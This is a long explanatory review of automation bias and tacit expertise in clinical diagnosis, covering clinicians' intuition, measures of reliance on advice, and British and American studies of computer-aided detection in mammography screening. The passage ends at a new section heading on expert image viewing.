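# Automation bias and tacit expertise when AI enters clinical diagnosis

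## How clinicians diagnose, and what automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. In medicine the machine is usually decision support software, which gives a clinician a finding, score, warning or suggested diagnosis but leaves the decision to the clinician. Such software ranges from programs that print an interpretation beside a heart tracing to AI systems that mark suspected cancers on a scan. Hospitals buy it largely to reduce diagnostic error. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites estimates that such errors affect about 12 million adults a year in American outpatient care, and that across all settings they kill or permanently disable roughly 795,000 Americans a year. Accurate software does not automatically reduce these errors, because clinicians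 still have to decide when to believe it. They decide partly with tacit knowledge, which a person uses skilfully but cannot fully put into words.

### A phone call about chest pain

*Expert decision-making in clinicians* (Irvine, Van Der Meer and Megiddo, 2025) describes an ordinary kind of medical judgement from the doctor's own point of view. Nicola Irvine, the lead author, had been a consultant (a senior hospital doctor) in acute medicine for eleven years. For the study, she took telephone referrals at a British teaching hospital and wrote down her thoughts during each call or straight after it.

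In one call a paramedic described a 42-year-old woman with chest pain. Irvine had to decide whether the woman needed urgent assessment, which meant ruling out the dangerous causes but not yet finding the actual one. The urgent outpatient clinic came to mind within the paramedic's first sentences, and the woman's age made the case feel less pressing. Irvine knew that youth can be a lazy reason for reassurance, so she looked for evidence against her impression, scanning the woman's record for recent hospital attendances, listed conditions and medication while the paramedic talked. Then three terms appeared in her mind like typed text: ACS (acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart), PE (pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung) and dissection (a tear in the wall of the aorta). The first two vanished when she reread a letter from a recent attendance, and "dissection" stayed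 until she had looked at a recent chest X-ray for a couple of seconds. She decided that the woman did not need to come in urgently and planned outpatient tests.

Irvine could explain why she distrusted her first impression, where she looked, and what she was looking for. Other steps came to her without any reasoning that she describes. She knew at once which details were irrelevant, but gives no rule for telling them apart. She thought of the three diagnoses without going through a list. She "immediately" knew that she needed the X-ray, and she doesn't say what on the film reassured her.

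Irvine also observed five other consultants and three trainees, and the study covers 67 decisions. The consultants described much the same experience. One solution came to mind, they checked it, and if it passed they looked no further. Trainees reacted to the important details at about the same moments but did not trust what occurred to them, so they asked more questions and mostly compared several options. Two of the consultants also tried to judge over the phone whether a patient had COVID-19, which was outside their expertise. These decisions did not come easily, the calls dragged, and both consultants felt uneasy about their decisions afterwards.

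These findings come from one department and rely heavily on self-report. Irvine and colleagues concede that people may later describe a half-conscious process as a more orderly series of steps than it was. The study is good evidence of how experts reach judgements, but it did not check patients' outcomes, so it provides no evidence of how often those judgements are right.

### Knowing more than one can tell

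The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the general point that "we know more than we can tell". A person can ride a bicycle, for example, without being able to state how. In *An embodied cognition based model of medical experts' tacit knowledge*, Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe a distinction that later philosophers added, between tacit knowledge that people could put into words but usually leave unsaid and tacit knowledge that can't be put into words. People who design software around what clinicians know can learn the first kind by asking, but have to infer the second from behaviour. Irvine's wish for an X-ray probably belongs to the first kind, since textbooks explain that a torn aorta can change the outline of the chest, but her two-second look at the film may belong to the second.

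Doctors in other specialties give similar reports. Raoust, Bergström and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making during obstetric emergencies*, interviewed 17 Swedish obstetricians and gynaecologists. One said decisions come fast "cause you just recognize the situation". Another said after many years "sometimes you can't really say" why you did one thing and not another. British family doctors interviewed for *GPs' use of gut feelings when assessing cancer risk* struggled to say what a gut feeling is, and some worried about sounding unscientific, yet they treated such feelings as part of competent work.

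A judgement that its owner cannot explain may still have grounds. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling*, a study of children with respiratory infections, the clinicians' sense that something was wrong went together with the child's pallor, energy, breathing and temperature. Statistics can recover cues of this kind whether or not the doctor could have listed them. Other cues are harder to recover. *Diagnosing intuition* retells the case of a family doctor who heard over the phone that a three-year-old had diarrhoea and was "behaving strangely", broke off morning surgery, and found meningococcal meningitis. The doctor knew the family well, and may have caught a change in the mother's voice or known that she would not ring over nothing. (Doctors retell the hunches that came true. Nobody publishes the visits that turned up a stomach bug.)

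### Recognition, analysis and the dispute over intuition

The standard description of such thinking is dual-process theory, which distinguishes two modes. System 1 is fast and intuitive and recognises patterns, while System 2 is slow and analytical and forms and tests hypotheses. Experts move between the two, as Irvine did when she questioned her first impression.

In medicine, the fast mode draws on illness scripts, which are mental summaries of who tends to get a disease, what goes wrong in the body and what signs and symptoms appear. A script for pulmonary embolism might include recent surgery or long bed rest, a clot that travels to the lung, and sudden breathlessness with sharp chest pain. A doctor who has seen many cases can recall the whole script from a few matching features, without going through it item by item, and then notices anything that doesn't match as something to check.

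Researchers disagree about whether this fast mode mainly helps or mainly harms judgment. The "heuristics and biases" school, which Daniel Kahneman helped to found, collected the systematic errors that mental shortcuts produce. The "naturalistic decision making" school, led by Gary Klein, watched experts such as firefighters at work and was impressed by how well they did without deliberating. In 2009 Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to settle where each school was right. They concluded that an intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn those regularities. A person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, explain that this learning requires immediate and accurate feedback,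 which experience can supply only if the task is predictable.

Medicine meets these conditions unevenly. An anaesthetist sees within a minute what a drug does to a patient's blood pressure. A doctor who reads screening mammograms and clears a woman with an early cancer may not learn of the mistake for years, if ever. Irvine's telephone work falls somewhere in between, because a consultant sees the patients who come in but can easily lose track of those who do not.

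There is only weak evidence that slower thinking prevents diagnostic error, though people who regard intuition as the chief source of error tend to infer that it would. Sánchez reads the literature as showing that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at the biases has brought inconsistent benefit. Speed also does not separate good diagnosticians from bad ones. Irvine and colleagues point out that in experiments, experts and novices both form hypotheses early, often before they have all the data, and the experts are more often right. They also complain that studies of mental shortcuts have concentrated on the harm and recruited few real experts.

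The evidence for intuition is also limited. *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice* cites research in which the doctor's feeling that "something is wrong" was the most important sign of serious infection in a child, but notes that evidence on the diagnostic value of gut feelings is scarce. Kahneman and Klein's conditions seem the most useful approach because they can be used to assess intuition for a particular task rather than in general. The answer may differ between examining a sick child in person and interpreting a faint shadow on a mammogram.

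### Software as one more cue

Lana Tikhomirov, Carolyn Semmler and colleagues applied this research to AI in *Medical Artificial Intelligence for Clinicians* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2024). They argue that medical AI has reached the market with too little regard for how clinicians think. In the University of Adelaide's announcement of the paper, *Bridging the chasm between technology and clinicians*, Tikhomirov explains its central idea, cue utilisation: with experience, clinicians learn which features of a scene deserve attention, and these guide what they look at next. For example, the brightness of a nodule on a mammogram can point to a type of tumour, and the symptoms on the request form can change how readily a radiologist sees a finding. (Trained readers can even sense that a mammogram is abnormal within about half a second, an impression that researchers call gist.) On this account,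 an AI model decides without such context, and it cannot question its dataset in the way that medical schools teach doctors to question what they have learned. Tikhomirov wants hospitals to use AI "more like a clinical drug rather than a device", which presumably means studying its effects on the people who use it.

The paper draws on existing research and reports no new experiment. Its claim about context also depends on the system, since a model given the request form with the image has that cue too. Its complaint about neglected research is better supported. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI from 2015 to October 2025. Only 57 explicitly measured trust, and 41 of those did so by asking clinicians how much they trusted the system, which is a weak guide to what they do when the system is wrong. Newer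 work also fits Tikhomirov's view that clinicians rely on cues. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, clinicians interpreted an AI system's risk predictions using viral load and CD4 cell count, the two laboratory values they already relied on.

### Automation bias and its relatives

Psychologists studying aviation worked on the problem well before most of medicine did. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in the 1990s. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people rely on the machine's output instead of carefully looking for and weighing information themselves.

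The definition covers two kinds of error. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. A commission error is doing something wrong because the machine advised it. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on chatbots in infectious disease medicine, cites an example in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases ended in unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

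Whether omission or commission errors are more common seems to depend on the set-up. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), describes a 1997 aviation study in which the omission rate was 55% and nobody made a commission error. But two studies by Skitka and colleagues found that commission errors were more common.

Automation bias is closely related to complacency, which AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes as poor monitoring of a system, especially a highly reliable one. Human-factors researchers long associated automation bias, too, with people who had to watch several things at once, such as pilots. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) also found it among people with a single task, typically a diagnosis, where the machine's answer was hard to check. A doctor can check a suggested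 dose against a table in a few seconds, but a radiologist who wants to check a suspicious mark has to read the image again, with the same tacit skill as before and now with the mark in view.

Anchoring is judging too close to the first answer seen, whether it came from a person or a machine. To measure how far people move towards advice, researchers often use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

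Here *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. For example, a pathologist might first put the share of tumour cells in a sample at 40%, get 60% from the software and settle on 50%. The weight is then 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make this kind of estimate on 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate available. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI system's estimate had nearly as much weight as the expert's own earlier one, and more under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues call this moderate anchoring. The label is debatable because they also note that giving half the weight to independent, well-meant advice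 is generally rational, so a shift towards the AI system's estimate could reflect either bias or good judgement.

People can also give advice too little weight. Rosbach and colleagues report that in earlier research on advice of all kinds, people shifted their judgement only about 30% of the way towards the advice on average, although family doctors who judged cancer risk with AI shifted about 54%. Under-reliance means rejecting or underweighting machine advice when it is right, and over-reliance means following it when it is wrong. Economists later modelled under-reliance in an experiment with 227 radiologists. Goddard noted in 2012 that clinical researchers had deliberately studied doctors who ignored decision support far more than doctors who followed it into error. Pilots and doctors may prefer their own judgement partly because it lets them feel in control.

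### Counting both kinds of mistake

To tell over-reliance from under-reliance, a researcher has to know whether the advice was right. Suppose that a tool advises on 1,000 screening mammograms, and that for each woman it recommends either recall (calling her back for further tests) or no recall. With invented counts, the results might look like this:

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice | Total |
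|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Advice is wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that the clinician followed, which is 30 / (30 + 70) = 30%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that the clinician rejected, which is 90 / (810 + 90) = 10%. Omission and commission errors are both counted in the cell with 30 cases, because the tool's advice is wrong both when it recommends no recall for a woman with cancer and when it raises a false alarm.

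The lower rate does more damage in this example. Under-reliance causes 90 errors and over-reliance 30, because good advice is nine times as common as bad. The clinician ends up right in 880 cases, fewer than the 900 that the tool would have got right alone. Now imagine a training course that makes clinicians more sceptical, so that over-reliance falls from 30% to 15% while under-reliance rises from 10% to 15%. The course prevents 15 errors and adds 45. (Whether that is a bad bargain depends on which errors they are, since a missed cancer costs more than an unnecessary recall.)

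A clinician who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. Suppose that would have happened in 18 of the 30 cases. Then the advice changed 12 decisions for the worse, which is 12% of the cases with wrong advice but 1.2% of all cases. Researchers isolate the effect of the advice either by using a control group that gets none or by recording each clinician's answer before and after the advice. Goddard calls a switch from a right answer to a wrong one a negative consultation, and regards it as the clearest measure of automation bias.

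### Where the 26% figure comes from

An often-quoted estimate is that wrong decision support raises the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. Papers credit this estimate to different sources. Rosbach and colleagues, for example, credit it to Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review, but the calculation already appears in Goddard's thesis from April 2012.

Goddard started from 13,821 papers, kept 74 studies, and found four from healthcare that were similar enough to pool. Three tested doctors reading electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's mistaken interpretation. The fourth tested whether nurses noticed errors in computer-generated and handwritten drug-infusion orders for children. Clinicians got 54% of decisions wrong (231 of 427) with the faulty computer output and 42% (172 of 407) without it. The pooled risk ratio, which weights the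 studies by their precision, was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

So the 26% is a relative increase. If 42 decisions in 100 would have been wrong without advice, bad advice raises the number to about 53. It does not mean that clinicians follow a quarter of the wrong advice they get. The cases were also hard, as the error rate without advice shows. Goddard describes the analysis as small and indicative. Two of the four studies showed a clear effect: an ECG experiment by Hillson in 1995 (risk ratio 1.24) and another by Southern in 2009 (1.57). The confidence intervals of the other two included no effect. The direction was the same in all four, which is some reassurance. Lyell and Coiera give a reason for caution about the wider literature, in which few studies tested the bias statistically against a control condition. All four of Goddard's studies also predate modern AI, so the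 26% should not be used as a forecast for a present-day system.

In four studies that recorded clinicians' answers before and after they used decision support or other electronic information, negative consultations, in which a clinician switched from a right answer to a wrong one, occurred in 6% to 11% of cases. These are mostly shares of all cases, including those where the computer was helpful, so they aren't comparable with the 26%. The benefits in the same studies were often larger. In one, 6% of cases went from right to wrong and 12% gained the correct diagnosis. In another, correct answers rose from 29% to 50% even though 7% of cases went from right to wrong. Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists, who used a current type of AI, made such switches at a similar rate, about 7%, and also performed better overall. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting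 errors larger.

Regulators rely on clinicians to catch AI's errors. According to Strong and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them and intervene. AHRQ describes the clinician as "the final filter" but warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently.

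## Computer-aided detection in British breast screening

Long before current AI, readers of mammograms worked with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on an image. American regulators approved one such system, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in 1998, and British researchers then tested it on readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme. On average it made no difference, but closer study of the same readers' decisions suggested that CAD had helped them find some cancers and led them to miss others.

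### The intended routine

Hartswood and Procter (2000) write in *Computer-aided mammography* that breast screening requires keen perception to find features that may be small and faint, and sophisticated interpretation to classify them. R2 built ImageChecker to help with perception. The software analysed a digitised copy of the X-ray film and marked places where it detected a possible mass or calcification (a deposit of calcium). Readers were instructed to examine the films in the normal way, then look at the marked copy and return to anything they had overlooked. The reader had to decide whether a marked area looked like cancer.

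*Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, cites tests in which ImageChecker marked up to 90% of cancers but put an average of 2.06 marks on each case (four images, two of each breast). At that rate, a thousand screening cases would carry about 2,000 marks, nearly all of them false, because only about five women in a thousand screened have cancer. The chapter also quotes a warning from the device's label that a user "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" by the device's failure to mark it.

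The rule let readers treat a CAD mark as grounds for more suspicion, but not the absence of a mark as grounds for less. Readers who followed it would still catch every cancer they would have caught alone, and the only possible drawbacks of CAD were extra reading time and some unnecessary recalls.

### A trial with no average effect

In British screening, two readers usually interpret each case, and a group discussion often settles the final decision. The national health technology programme funded a trial partly to find out whether a less qualified reader with CAD could replace a radiologist as the second reader. Radiographers, who take the X-rays and can train to read them, were the obvious candidates.

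*Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) reports the results of a study at five screening centres. Thirty radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians read 180 cases twice, once with CAD and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. Sixty of the women had cancer. Routine screening had found 40 of the cancers, and the other 20 were interval cancers, which came to light between screening rounds. A panel had since classified the original all-clears in those 20 cases as mistakes.

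In Taylor and colleagues' first experiment, computer-aided detection (CAD) did not significantly change readers' sensitivity or specificity. They designed a second experiment to favour the software. All 44 cancers in it were ones that a reader had previously missed, and they gave preference to those that CAD marked. Among 35 readers, sensitivity was 81% with CAD and 78% without, and specificity was 87% with CAD and 86% without. Neither difference quite reached statistical significance. CAD also raised costs, and Taylor and colleagues concluded that the case for using it in the national programme had not been made.

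The simplest explanation would be that readers ignored the marks. A group at City University in London, led by Eugenio Alberdi, doubted this. Most of its members were reliability engineers, whose field studies how the failure of one component affects the rest of a system, and they treated the reader and the software as two components. For Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, the first step was to work out what CAD could have achieved. Without it, readers had made the wrong decision in 741 of 2,994 readings of cancers, or 24.7%. In 314 of those readings CAD had marked the cancer correctly. If readers had acted on every correct mark, and lost nothing elsewhere, the error rate would have fallen to

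$$\frac{741 - 314}{2994} = 14.3\%$$

When computer-aided detection (CAD) had marked a cancer correctly, readers went from a wrong decision without CAD to a right one with it 147 times, and from right to wrong 113 times. When CAD had missed the cancer, they went from wrong to right 73 times and from right to wrong 89 times. The net gain was 18 correct decisions in almost 3,000. Some of this switching is ordinary inconsistency, since experts often change their minds when they read the same film again. But inconsistency alone would not make the direction of the switches depend on whether CAD was right, and that dependence was statistically significant (p = 0.027).

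### The cancers that CAD missed

The trial included only about 16 cancers that CAD had missed, too few for a detailed study of what readers do when the software fails. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. CAD had marked the cancer correctly in 10 of those 30, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in 9.

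Twenty readers from the trial read this set with CAD. Nobody told them that the software would do much worse than before, and the researchers tried to hide the decline by keeping the number of correctly marked cancers close to that in the earlier sets.

The study aimed to measure how often readers erred when CAD did, so it included no readings without CAD. Average sensitivity was 52%, compared with 76% for readers with CAD in the trial. Either the missing marks had misled the readers or these cancers were hard to see. To find out, the group recruited 19 other readers, who read the same films without CAD and reached an average sensitivity of 68%. The table shows the share of correct decisions, meaning recall for a woman with cancer and no recall for a healthy one.

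| Case | 20 readers with CAD | 19 readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with false marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for the cancers that CAD had left unmarked. Two of the women with these cancers were not recalled by anyone in the CAD group. Of the 19 readers without CAD, six recalled one of these women and four recalled the other. The differences were statistically significant for both groups of missed cancers and for healthy women without marks, but not for correctly marked cancers or healthy women with false marks.

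Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. Six senior readers looked at all 30 again, knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers used their judgements to class six as probably undetectable. CAD had left four of these unmarked and had marked the other two in the wrong place. Without these six, average sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without. For the remaining unmarked cancers, it was 33% with CAD and 54% without, and for the remaining wrongly marked ones, 55% and 67%. All these differences remained significant, but the comparison of 33% with 54% is based on only five cancers.

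The larger weakness is that the researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups, because they designed the second study in response to the first. Alberdi and colleagues describe the groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

The table is a further reason for caution, because readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row, including healthy women and women whose cancers CAD had marked correctly. The averages imply that readers without CAD recalled the women with "undetectable" cancers in nearly half of all readings, and readers with CAD in about a sixth. If those cancers were invisible, the readers were reacting to something else on the film. So part of the gap looks like a general difference in willingness to recall. The two groups may have differed in this from the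 start, or CAD may have made its users more reluctant to recall.

An American study avoids the problem of unequal groups. As Alberdi and colleagues describe in their handbook chapter, the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. With CAD, they recognised more of the visible cancers that it marked and fewer of those that it left unmarked. In another experiment, with seven radiologists, researchers varied the quality of the marks, and readers missed more cancers in unmarked areas when the marks were poor. Together, these results make it fairly likely that missing marks also caused some of the errors in the British study. None of the three studies shows how often this happens in a clinic. In the British study, half the women had cancer and CAD missed two thirds of the cancers, and both proportions are far from normal.

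Some of the British readers seem not to have noticed how many cancers the software was missing. Only ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

### Stopping early or thinking again

Alberdi and colleagues proposed two explanations for these omission errors. Readers may see a mammogram without marks, relax, and stop searching before they reach the cancer. Psychologists studying automation in aviation had already attributed omission errors to this kind of loss of vigilance. Alternatively, readers may find the sign, feel unsure what it is, and decide that it is harmless because CAD has not marked it.

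If readers actually finish searching before they look at the marks, the marks cannot make them stop early. But this precaution does not keep them from looking at the marked copy and then doubting an ambiguous shadow they had already found.

The group later added a third possibility in the handbook chapter. A reader who knows that CAD marks will follow may let a doubtful feature pass at the first look, expecting CAD to flag it if it matters. If no mark appears, the case stays at "no recall". If the feature is a cancer, the reader has missed one that he or she would have recalled without CAD, despite following the instructions and never reversing a decision. This shift would also fit the lower recall in every row of the table.

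In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) went back to the paper forms on which the trial's readers had drawn each feature they noticed and rated how suspicious it was. They analysed the forms for 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. When CAD had not correctly marked a cancerous feature, readers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to record it with CAD than without it, and 3.7 points less likely to rate it suspicious. When CAD had marked the feature correctly, they were 1.6 points more likely to record it and 2.0 points more likely to rate it suspicious. False marks made readers 4.9 points more likely to rate a harmless feature suspicious.

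These results are hard to square with the idea that readers ignored CAD. They do not settle how a missing mark does its harm, because a reader who sees a feature and dismisses it may draw nothing, just like a reader who never saw it. (Eye-tracking can tell the two apart, since it records whether the reader's gaze reached the cancer.)

The forms also showed that 13.5% of the recall decisions for these women were right by luck, because the reader had recalled a woman with cancer on the basis of a feature other than the cancer. This happened 196 times with CAD and 196 times without. It probably also explains why readers recalled women whose cancers did not show on the film. If a trial counts only recalls, these decisions count as successes, even though the follow-up tests might concentrate on the wrong part of the breast.

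### What readers made of the marks

Mark Hartswood, Rob Procter and other sociologists and computer scientists instead watched readers at work, both in the trial and in everyday screening, for about a month in total. They filmed the sessions and asked readers to think aloud. In *‘Repairing’ the Machine* (2003), they argue from this fieldwork that conventional trials fail to capture the social and collaborative side of medical work.

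In the reading room, readers could look at a woman's earlier mammograms and medical records. They knew that a colleague would read the same films, and they could discuss doubtful cases. In the trial, each reader decided as if alone, with only the films and the marks. The trial therefore could not show how a mark that puzzles a lone reader would affect readers in the reading room. It might matter less to a reader who can compare the area with an image from three years earlier, or more if two colleagues both defer to it.

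The observers noticed that readers were keen to have a reason for each mark. ImageChecker gave none, so the readers supplied their own. A reader might say that the software had reacted to a composite shadow, where ordinary tissues overlap, and that the area was benign because they could see the separate layers. Sometimes a reader could not explain a mark and said, "I don't know why it's prompted that." Over time readers developed what the researchers call a "biography" of the tool, a set of beliefs about what it would and would not mark. They often said that they had expected a particular mark, then dismissed it because they had already judged the feature benign.

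Readers learned what the software tended to mark much as they had learned the look of normal breast tissue, by seeing many examples. But this was hard to learn well, because a reader who explained away a mark did not find out that day whether it was on a cancer. In a 2005 paper combining the fieldwork with the trial's statistics, Alberdi and colleagues found that some of the marks readers dismissed were correct.

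The observers also saw readers use CAD for interpretation, which the instructions ruled out. One reader, looking at dense breast tissue that was difficult to read, said, "This is a case where without the prompt I'd probably let it go." The reader did not think the feature looked like a mass but leaned towards recall because of the mark. Others treated the lack of a mark as a reason not to recall. Such remarks are the most direct evidence for the reinterpretation account. The 2005 paper also reports that the group found no evidence of readers paying less attention in the trial or the follow-up. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because none of the group's methods measured where readers looked.

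### When a missing mark is good evidence

Using a missing mark in this way broke the rules, but Alberdi and colleagues point out that it can be rational. Most mammograms had marks, and most marks were false. A mammogram without marks was therefore unusual and more likely to come from a healthy woman.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\text{odds of cancer after seeing no marks} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{no marks} \mid \text{cancer})}{P(\text{no marks} \mid \text{healthy})}$$

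Suppose, with invented round figures, that CAD leaves 25% of healthy women's mammograms unmarked but only 5% of those that show cancer. A reader sees an ambiguous shadow and puts the chance of cancer at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If CAD has left that mammogram unmarked, the odds fall by a factor of five, to 1 to 20, and the chance of cancer falls to about 5%. A reader who ignores the absence of marks therefore loses information about how likely cancer is.

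But the 5% is an average over all cancers, and CAD tended to fail on the same ones as the readers. In the trial it correctly marked 37 of the 45 cancers that readers found easier, but only four of the 15 they found hardest. Suppose CAD leaves 25% of the hard cancers without any marks, the same share as for healthy women. If the ambiguous shadow is either harmless or one of these hard cancers, the fraction in the formula is 1, so the blank copy carries no information and the chance of cancer is still 20%. A reader who has learned from experience that blank copies are reassuring will lower it to 5% anyway. Readers are also most likely to look for extra evidence in ambiguous cases.

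For this reason the researchers had doubts about simply telling readers to ignore missing marks. They thought the instruction might be psychologically impossible to follow, and it is also generally bad advice. They suggested teaching readers a rule of thumb for giving a missing mark roughly the right weight. Such a rule would have to vary with the difficulty of the case, but a reader who overlooks a cancer, or takes it for normal tissue, does not know that the case is difficult.

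### Weaker and stronger readers

If CAD helps with easy cancers and hurts with hard ones, its effect should also depend on the reader's skill. A weak reader misses some easy cancers, which CAD usually marks, and would miss most of the hard ones even without CAD. A strong reader already finds most of the easy cancers, so CAD adds little there and may lead the reader to miss hard cancers they would otherwise have found.

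Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for this pattern in the original trial. They defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. For each reader they calculated a score for discriminating ability, also without CAD:

$$\text{discriminating ability} = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

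Scores range from 0 for a reader who recalls women at random to 1 for a perfect reader. A reader who recalls 80% of the cancers and clears 85% of the healthy women scores 0.65. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then fitted a statistical model of how the chance of a correct recall changed with difficulty and ability, with and without CAD.

CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less discriminating readers on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six most discriminating readers on the 15 difficult cancers, it lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). Those six had recalled 40% of the difficult cancers without CAD, against 29% for everyone else, so the loss was larger than their advantage. Because the small gain applied to far more decisions, it amounts to about 32 extra correct decisions, against about 13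 lost, which is how two real effects could produce an average close to zero.

Taylor and colleagues had found no evidence in the same data that CAD affected able and less able readers differently. The later analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues is exploratory, because they chose the cut-off of 0.65 after seeing where harm appeared in the model's results. Their result for the strongest readers is based on only six people and 89 decisions without CAD.

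Regression to the mean could also explain the result. Readers who score highest in one session have usually had some luck and tend to do worse in another, whether or not they use CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the explanation because readers' ability scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity, but the correlation was close to significance (p = 0.08). The 2008 analysis of individual features provides better support because it averaged each reader's ability over both sessions to avoid this problem. It also found that CAD's marks helped the less effective readers and seemed to hurt the top 10% to 20%. However, it used data from the same trial, so the pattern still needed to be confirmed with new readers.

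### CAD in routine American use

By then CAD was common in the United States, where Medicare and many private insurers paid for it. The evidence from clinics was mixed at first. Alberdi and colleagues cite three studies in which radiologists found significantly more cancers with CAD, and others in which it made a negligible difference.

One of the largest early studies covered 43 American facilities and more than 200,000 women screened between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced the CAD system ImageChecker in those years. Their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD came from women with cancer, too few to distinguish this rise from chance. The facilities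 had also decided for themselves whether to adopt CAD, so something else may have changed at the same time.

The American readers recalled more healthy women with CAD, while the British readers in the 2004 follow-up recalled fewer. Recalls rise when readers follow up false marks, which leads to more commission errors. They fall when readers are reassured by the absence of marks, and omission errors then increase. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on the number of false marks and on how readily readers recall women without CAD, so an average from one country is a poor guide to another.

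A much larger American study, published in 2015, compared about 500,000 digital mammograms read with CAD between 2003 and 2009 with about 130,000 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was almost identical, and readers found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way. Among radiologists who had read both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it. Although this study was also observational, it weakens a defence of CAD that Taylor and colleagues had raised in 2005, that readers might do better once they had longer to get used to the marks.

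Explanations for the failure are both technical and human. Taylor and colleagues stressed that the software produced too many false marks, was relatively poor at detecting subtle cancers, and could not help readers decide what a marked feature was. Alberdi's group added that its errors overlapped too much with the readers' own. Even a tool with high average sensitivity is of little use if it catches only what its user would have caught anyway. The group proposed tuning CAD to better detect the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss, even if its overall accuracy did not improve.

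The human explanations are distraction by false marks, reassurance by missing ones, and a shift in the threshold for recall. They are closely tied to the technical explanations, since a missing mark is reassuring largely because CAD marks so many healthy mammograms. Alberdi and colleagues doubt that experience would correct the human errors, because experienced readers learn that the tool can fail but also that it is usually right. They suggest that the software could require readers to record their own findings before it displays any marks, and could leave out marks on features that readers have already noted. Clinics could also add an occasional fictitious case with wrong marks to the normal workload, to remind readers what a failure looks like.

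More accurate software would remove many false marks and find more subtle cancers, but it would not necessarily make readers less dependent on it. If a program marks few healthy women and misses few cancers, the absence of a mark is stronger evidence that a woman is healthy. Readers then have more reason to trust the program, including in the rare case where it is wrong.

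## How experts look at images, and how AI changes it

The British researchers who studied computer-aided detection (CAD) could not tell how a missing mark led a reader to miss a cancer, because nobody had recorded where the readers looked. A reader might have stopped searching early, or might have seen the cancer and dismissed it. Other researchers have since used eye-tracking cameras to record where readers look when they work with current AI systems. Their results are easier to interpret if we know how experts look at images unaided, because experts form part of their judgement before they have properly begun to search.

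### A half-second glimpse

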